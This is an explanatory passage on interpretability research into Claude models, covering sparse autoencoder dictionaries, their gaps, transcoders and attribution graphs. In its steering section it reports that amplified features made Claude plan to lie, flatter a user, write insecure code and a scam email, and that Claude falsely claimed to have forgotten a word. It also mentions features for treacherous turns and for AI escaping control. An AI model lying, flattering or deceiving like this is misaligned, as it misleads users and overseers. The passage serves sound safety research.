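| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each sparse autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

A feature counted as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million features were alive. Some of the others may have been rare rather than dead, since a feature that activates once in 20 million tokens would usually be inactive throughout a sample of that size.

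### From a bridge to a bug

One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also active, more weakly, on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers trained the dictionary only on text, but the feature is also active on photographs of the bridge. When they tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, this feature had the highest average activation every time.

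When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a similarly modified version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day in May 2024. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Other features were more abstract. One activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on calls with invalid input, so it seems to represent errors in code generally. When the researchers raised its activation on a correct program, Claude made up an error message. When they made its activation strongly negative on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

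A feature for addition was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the adding. The researchers increased this feature's activation while Claude evaluated a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

The researchers also looked for intermediate steps in Claude's reasoning. They asked it to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features that did most to favor "Sacramento" over "Albany" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Looking only at the most active features would not have revealed this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had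 little effect, as expected. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output, and intermediate steps did not show up in the middle layer.

### Deception, flattery and hidden strength

The team also searched for features related to ways in which a model could cause harm. It found features for biological weapons, manipulation, self-improving AI, "treacherous turns" and "biding time", among others. Steering with some of them changed Claude's behavior:

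| Feature | Activation, relative to its observed maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | 5 times | Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Claude called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
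| Scam emails | 10 times | Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

These results are good evidence that the features can influence behavior in the way their labels suggest. However, the activations were far above any the researchers had seen in ordinary text, so the results are much weaker evidence of what the features do at normal levels.

In a case study closer to practical use, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but Claude said that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

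Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will represent betrayal, and representing lies is different from telling them. The texts that activated the features most strongly support this reading. Those for the treacherous-turn feature included a complaint about a company that changes its behavior after a takeover, and those for the feature about biding time included film dialogue about revenge.

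The same caution applies to how Claude represents itself. Questions like "What is it like to be you?" activated features for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control. Claude may just be using these features to explain that it has no emotions or that its training makes it harmless. The researchers thought it would be more informative to study when safety-related features activate, for instance when someone asks about Claude's goals or tricks it into ignoring its training. They stressed that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

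### London boroughs and rare concepts

To test how complete the dictionaries were, the researchers chose concepts that Claude clearly knew. They gave Claude a short text ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, and a person judged whether any explanation identified that specific concept.

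Claude could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may have missed a few features that ranked below the top five.

The researchers then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. In all four categories and all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below:

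1 / (number of features in use)

For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This limits the test, because a list of features could describe many more concepts than it has entries. But someone checking the list for a dangerous concept would have to know which combination of features to look for.

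Templeton and colleagues did not estimate how many features the model has, but they thought the set they had found was quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of complete, even for the one layer they studied. With current methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They concluded that the field would need far more efficient algorithms.

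The compute needed rises so quickly because learning rare features takes more data as well as a larger autoencoder. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Compute then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as many features would take 10,000 times as much compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found slower growth on GPT-4, with the data needed growing roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, 100 times as many features would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They expected the trend to break down eventually, since otherwise the amount of data per feature would approach zero.

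### The dark matter of neural networks

In a short note of July 2024, *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, Olah roughly estimated how many features might be missing. The largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least 100 times as many features. Claude also knew who Olah was, but the team was a long way from finding a feature for him. Some features might stand for single memorized passages, in which case each would be extremely rare and there would be a great many of them.

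Olah compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but whose effects they can observe. Such features might make up the great majority of a model's features, although each would matter less than a common one. Unless dictionary learning became much more efficient, features below some frequency might be impossible to find. Olah suggested studying them indirectly.

A missing feature for a coffee shop matters little for most purposes, but a safety guarantee would also have to cover dangerous behavior that depends on equally rare features.

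### Features that are silent when they should be active

A dictionary can also have a feature for a concept that fails to activate on many instances of it. Templeton and colleagues had checked mainly that the concept was present when a feature was active. In the same month as Olah's note, Turner, Jermyn and Batson, also at Anthropic, tested whether the feature was active when the concept was present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, three concepts the paper had used to illustrate its features. In most of the highly relevant passages, the corresponding feature was not active on any token. For example, the tourist attractions feature did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat.

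Other features often responded to the missed passages. For example, one that was active near the word "brain" responded to some of the passages that the brain-science feature missed. A concept may therefore be represented by several features, each covering some of its uses. But the researchers could not account for all the clear cases this way, and they warned that the dictionary might not capture everything Claude knew about important topics.

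Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified one cause of such gaps. They studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and looked for features that tracked the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Suppressing this feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but suppressing it had almost no effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component. The feature for "short" had taken over the general feature's role on that word, which the researchers call absorption.

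Training rewards absorption whenever one feature implies another. In a simplified version of their toy model, a general feature is active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The two directions are perpendicular, and each feature has a strength of 1. A dictionary can represent them in two ways:

- With one entry for each feature, the average sum of activations is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.
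- With absorption, the general entry is active only on the 20% of inputs without the specific feature. On the other 5%, a single entry points diagonally between the two directions and has an activation of √2. The average sum is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27.

Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 10%. It also helps a TopK autoencoder, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

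Absorption is worse than ordinary feature splitting, where a reader can find all the parts and see how they fit together. A feature that has lost a few cases still looks right in its strongest examples. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, identified first letters better than any dictionary feature did.

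The original absorption measure probably missed many cases, because it counted only those where the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly took over its role. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to cases where absorption is partial or several features share that role. First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. Nobody has a comparable answer key for deception, so a deception feature that failed to activate on some kinds of lie could easily go unnoticed.

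### Why separate runs disagree

Training the same autoencoder from different random starting weights also produces different lists of features. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between two runs was 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features. About 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight, and that share fell only slowly as they added runs.

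Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the disagreement may have a harmless explanation. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some features need more than one direction. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. A dictionary can represent any point on a circle with three directions 120° apart, by adding suitable amounts of the two nearest ones. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three directions together gives a dictionary that works just as well. Two runs could therefore represent the same circle with entirely different features.

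Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which some true features shared a region with few dimensions. Their autoencoders recovered the region in every run but divided it into different directions each time. In GPT-2, the features that did not reappear also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones.

Olah responded to the work on circles in another note of July 2024. He wrote that the linear representation hypothesis had combined the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features can be added together and scaled up or down. He considered the second claim much more important, and thought that most interpretability research could adapt to features with several dimensions. But every point on a circle has its own direction, so treating each direction as a feature gives an infinite set in which none is special. A complete list of features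 would then have to consist of whole circles and similar shapes, which standard sparse autoencoders do not identify.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A dictionary can look meaningful even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found the same in larger transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even an untrained network starts with a different vector for each token, so an autoencoder can find features for individual tokens, and these are easy to describe.

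Templeton and colleagues had used similar automated scores to show that features in Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to interpret than neurons. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the features were also clearly different from the neurons. Neither result shows that the model had learned the features. The evidence from behavior is stronger, because there is no reason to expect an untrained network to treat a misspelled variable in C and a division by zero in Python as the same kind of thing, and raising a feature in such a network would not make it write a plausible error message.

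### How much of the model a dictionary loses

Even a very large dictionary leaves out part of each activation. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the activations at one layer with its reconstructions. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the layer's contribution by Bricken and colleagues' measure, which compares the result with setting the activations to zero. But GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

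Both numbers can be true of the same dictionary. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and setting the layer's activations to zero raises it to 12. If replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction gives a loss of 2.2, the reconstruction has recovered 98% of the difference. But large models improve slowly with more training, so training a model to reach 2.0 instead of 2.2 may take about ten times as much computing power.

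The 10% figure shows that the dictionary misses much of what separates a very good model from a mediocre one, which is the part that most interests someone studying advanced abilities. It does not mean that the dictionary found 10% of GPT-4's features. The figure also covers only one layer, while studying a whole computation requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can add up.

Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but might never eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fitted the measurements better with a curve that left some error at any dictionary size. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise. If so, a model's dark matter includes both rare features that a bigger dictionary could find and a remainder that no dictionary of this kind would capture.

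### Better dictionaries, and uses for incomplete ones

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by starting each encoder with the same directions as its decoder and adding a term to the loss that trained dead features. Only 7% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead, compared with up to 90% without these changes. That left about 15 million working features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size. Their TopK design also reconstructed activations more accurately than an L1 penalty did with the same number of active features.

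These changes make dictionaries more accurate and reduce the computation they need, but the dictionaries remain incomplete. Absorption also occurs in TopK autoencoders, and their features vary more between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues improved consistency by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief training, it explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary. The training also made some of its features less stable again, which suggests that the less reproducible directions were useful.

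Many researchers have responded by expecting less of the method. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a full list of what a model uses. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that even a partial dictionary is useful. Once it exists, finding a feature for a new concept often takes only one or two prompts. It can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as the feature for internal conflict in the forgetting experiment. When Templeton and colleagues built linear probes from the same few prompts, they could not interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer Claude as intended.

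Probes do better when there are plenty of labeled examples. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that probes were better at detecting harmful requests.

Anthropic continued to use them, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behavior in the company's models. Investigators usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for the features that were active, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then watch for the same features in other transcripts. This works even with an incomplete dictionary, because the aim is to explain behavior already noticed.

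By then, having too many features to read was often a more immediate problem than missing some. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, most of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one conversation, an AI assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the new autoencoder concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

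They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of dictionary, and it preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often name specific words. The averaged features are easier to read because they leave out detail.

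## How an attribution graph is built

When Claude 3 Sonnet completed the sentence about Kobe Bryant's state, Templeton and colleagues could list the active features and switch them off one at a time. But they could not see how the feature for Kobe Bryant led to the one for California, because a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model and not the connections between points.

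*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described a way to map those connections for a single prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram showing which dictionary features raised or lowered the activity of others, and which affected the output. The researchers tried the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

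### Transcoders and crosscoders

MLP layers were the main obstacle. A feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines many neurons, whose nonlinear functions make it hard to divide the credit for a result. Suppose two features add 3 and 4 to the input of a neuron that computes ReLU(input − 5). The neuron's activation is 2. Removing either feature reduces it to 0, so each feature seems responsible for the whole result.

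Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the problem by replacing the neurons. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as:

L = |x̂ − MLP(x)|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

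Here x is the layer's input, x̂ is the prediction and z_i is the activation of feature i. Each feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and each later feature reads the stream through its own fixed vector. The connection between two features is therefore a weight that is the same for every input, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky's team found transcoders at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, accuracy and interpretability.

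If each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through the model needs a new feature in every layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose features can span several layers. The cross-layer transcoder in "Circuit Tracing" combines transcoders and crosscoders.

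### A substitute for the MLP layers

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features in that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

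ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) a_k

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. Training minimizes the squared prediction errors in all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c × |d_(ℓ,i)| × a_(ℓ,i))

In the penalty, d_(ℓ,i) is the list of everything feature i writes, and c is an adjustable number. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is, and it shrinks strong activations less.

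The dictionaries had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They take a lot of compute to train because most features need a separate decoder vector for each of many layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a dictionary of 5 million features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

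Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. In many transformers the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information or newer information will outweigh it. The researchers asked the 18-layer model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer.

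This simplification can also hide a real part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, so if the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

The replacement model is the original model with the cross-layer transcoder in place of all the MLP layers, and it can run by itself. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers made the test harder by leaving out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the original's that often is unreliable for explaining why the original gave a particular answer.

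### Matching one prompt exactly

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and make three changes to the replacement:

1. They fix every attention head's averaging weights at the recorded values.
2. They do the same for the amounts by which normalization rescales the stream before each layer reads it.
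3. At every token and layer, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

For example, if the true output is (3, 1) and the features predict (2.5, 1.2), the third step adds (0.5, −0.2). With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere.

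According to *Circuit Tracing*, the graph has four kinds of node:

- the embedding of each token in the prompt
- each active feature, at each token where it is active
- error nodes, which stand for the corrections in the third step
- the most likely output tokens, up to ten, that together have 95% of the probability

An edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation times a weight:

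A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

w_(s→t) = Σ_k e_t · (J_k d_(s,k))

Here d_(s,k) is the vector the source writes at layer k, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J_k is the combined effect of all the routes from the source to the target that pass through no other feature. Information that stays at the same token passes along the stream unchanged, apart from the fixed normalization. An attention head that moves information from token j to token i multiplies it by A_ij W_O W_V, which is also fixed once the attention weights are fixed.

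Suppose the source and target are at the same token, no attention head is involved, and normalization changes nothing. The source has an activation of 5 and, per unit of activation, writes (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2) at three layers, which add up to (1, 0.4). If the target reads with (0.6, 0.5), the weight is 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the edge is 5 × 0.8 = 4.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If the other edges in this example were 2, −1 and 0.5, the total input would be 5.5, and the feature's activation would also be 5.5 if that was above the threshold. It is clear how much credit each edge gets, unlike with the ReLU neuron, where credit was ambiguous.

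However, the graph takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku completed the name with "Sally", and the graph traced this to the earlier mention of "Sally". The graph did not show why the model attended to that earlier word, a step that the team's 2021 work on induction heads could explain.

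The same gap appeared when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that were active on correct options. When they activated these features on option C, Haiku answered "C". They still did not know how the attention heads used the features.

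### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes that matter least to the output. They take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If N is the table of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is:

B = N + N² + N³ + …

If one feature supplies half the input of a second feature, and the second supplies 60% of the input to the output, the path through both contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

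The table shows how the threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, with each node weighted by its importance.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
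| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then label the remaining features and group them into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features were active on "Digital". These features responded to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter mattered here, so they were treated as one group. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Group" in the same prompt, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to about 1%, and "ADA" became the most likely completion.

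People group the features by hand because none of the automatic methods the team tried could make all the distinctions it needed. The explanation therefore depends partly on human judgment. One group for Michael Jordan, for example, included a feature that was more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text when they studied arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every problem.

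Grouping partly makes up for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the largest dictionary, almost half of the relevant features were active on only one prompt. A bigger dictionary captures more of the model, but it also leaves more features for someone to group.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

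*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the 30-million-feature dictionary to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

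The simplified graph contains several routes to the answer:

- Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of capitals more likely.
- The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the probability of "Austin". They do this directly, and also indirectly through a "say Austin" group.
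- A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas.

The graph therefore suggests that Haiku used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. This is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph describes the local replacement model. The researchers tested it by steering the original model.

The researchers first run the original model and record its MLP outputs. In a second run, up to a chosen layer, they set these outputs to the recorded values plus the intended change in a feature's contribution. After that layer, the original model runs as usual, except that the attention weights stay fixed in the "Circuit Tracing" experiments. Some of the predicted effects on other features follow automatically from the arithmetic, so observing them doesn't confirm the predictions. The effects that pass through later MLP layers are informative, especially the change in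 the model's answer.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" groups became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas group mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

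The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, which gave them a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is strong evidence for the second step, because a memorized sentence about Dallas could not have produced "Sacramento". It does not measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. The researchers also had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, since zeroing them often had too little effect. They suspect the groups capture only part of each mechanism.

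*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a study from outside Anthropic, examined how much of such a graph carries over when the city changes. In prompts that included the Dallas and Oakland pair, 64% of early-layer features transferred, while later-layer features that promote a particular answer were more specialized. This fits the idea that the model uses the same method for different cities but changes some of the features involved.

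Anthropic also chose the Dallas prompt because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A forum post about *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* repeats an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for each prompt. Anthropic later released an open-source library, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, that lets outside researchers make these graphs for open models.

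### How much the graphs capture

The dictionaries fitted the small model better than the commercial one:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The obvious alternative to a trained dictionary is the model's own neurons. Weak neuron activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues set all those below a threshold to zero. A threshold high enough to make the remaining activations about as interpretable as dictionary features worsened the model's predictions much more than a transcoder did. Per-layer transcoders clearly outperformed the thresholded neurons on measures of accuracy and interpretability, and cross-layer transcoders did better still. The researchers still expected graphs made from raw neurons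 to be useful, and later work tested this.

To measure how much of a graph remains unexplained, the researchers used completeness and a stricter measure, the replacement score. This is the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt without reaching an error node. They published both scores for a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone":

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
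|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. The per-layer graph was almost as complete at each step but much less complete overall, probably because its paths were longer. In the graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, 64% remains explained after two steps. At 78% per step, only 37% remains explained after four.

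Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph can't be traced back past them. In one case, a user wrote to Haiku in scrambled spelling and capitals, asking for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The dictionary's training data probably included little text like this, and unusual inputs often matter most in a safety check.

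A graph with few errors can still describe the wrong mechanism, since a transcoder might predict an MLP layer's output in a different way than the layer computes it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn from the 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. A feature's influence over all paths also predicted changes in the output better than its direct edges or activation did.

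In a harder test, Anthropic's researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. Over more layers, the effects matched less closely, and their sizes could become very different. The mismatch was worse with larger dictionaries. The evidence therefore supports a broad account such as "Dallas activates Texas", especially over a few layers, much better than it supports the exact numbers along a long path.

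### Why one prompt is easier than all of them

The attention weights, normalization and error nodes in a graph come from one run of the model. A different prompt changes them and activates different features, so Haiku might find another state's capital in a different way. The proposal to rule out dangerous circuits would need connections that hold for every input.

Part of each edge does hold for every input. When information passes straight along the residual stream, the connection between two features depends only on what one writes and the other reads:

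V_(s→t) = Σ_k d_(s,k) · e_t

Researchers can calculate this weight without running a prompt. But millions of features share the stream, and their directions overlap, so nearly every pair has some connection. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest weights for a feature that makes the names of games more likely. Many linked it to features for unrelated subjects, such as base64, peptides and electric cars. If two features are never active together, a large positive weight between them has no effect. Even among the top one in a million weights, a considerable share joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

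The researchers reduced this interference by multiplying each weight by how active the source typically is when the target is active:

V_(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large sample of text. The game feature's strongest connections now included billiards, sudoku and Texas Hold'em. Limiting the analysis to a narrow task also helped. Most connections among features active on two-digit addition made sense. For example, features for adding 6 and 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5.

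Both fixes rely on a sample of inputs, and the adjusted weights also miss suppression. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the formula assigns their connection a value of zero, however strong it is. Connections through attention are even harder to handle, because the method does not explain which positions the attention heads attend to. Ameisen and colleagues described their goal as a circuit whose parts and connections are understandable and valid on every input, and acknowledged that an attribution graph is valid only for its own prompt.

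## What attribution graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes verse, adds numbers, works in several languages, refuses requests and explains its own reasoning. As before, they steered the original model to test the mechanisms that the graphs suggested.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that Haiku wrote the line without planning and chose a rhyming word only when it reached the end, as a model that predicts one token at a time could do.

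In the graph, features for the sound "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The rabbit features made "rabbit" more likely at the end of that line and a comparison such as "like a" more likely in the middle, so the planned word also influenced the words before it.

Several interventions at the line break supported this account:

- With the second line fixed up to "starving", suppressing the rabbit features cut the probability of "rabbit" from 81% to 2%. The probability of "habit" rose from 19% to 95%.
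- With only "His hunger was" in place, the same change made Haiku continue with "a powerful habit".
- When the researchers suppressed both words, added a feature for "green" and let Haiku rewrite the whole line, it ended about 73% of its lines with "green".

Adding the "green" feature at any other token had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

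The interventions were much stronger than normal activations, often ten times as strong, so they are weaker evidence of how much Haiku usually relies on these features. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack some of the features.

Haiku also used an unstated concept in a medical example. Asked which other symptom to check for in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits gallbladder and bile duct disorders, whose features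 were also active in the graph. In a case of possible heart failure, Haiku produced a sensible question about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it was comparing possible diagnoses.

### Two routes to a sum

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

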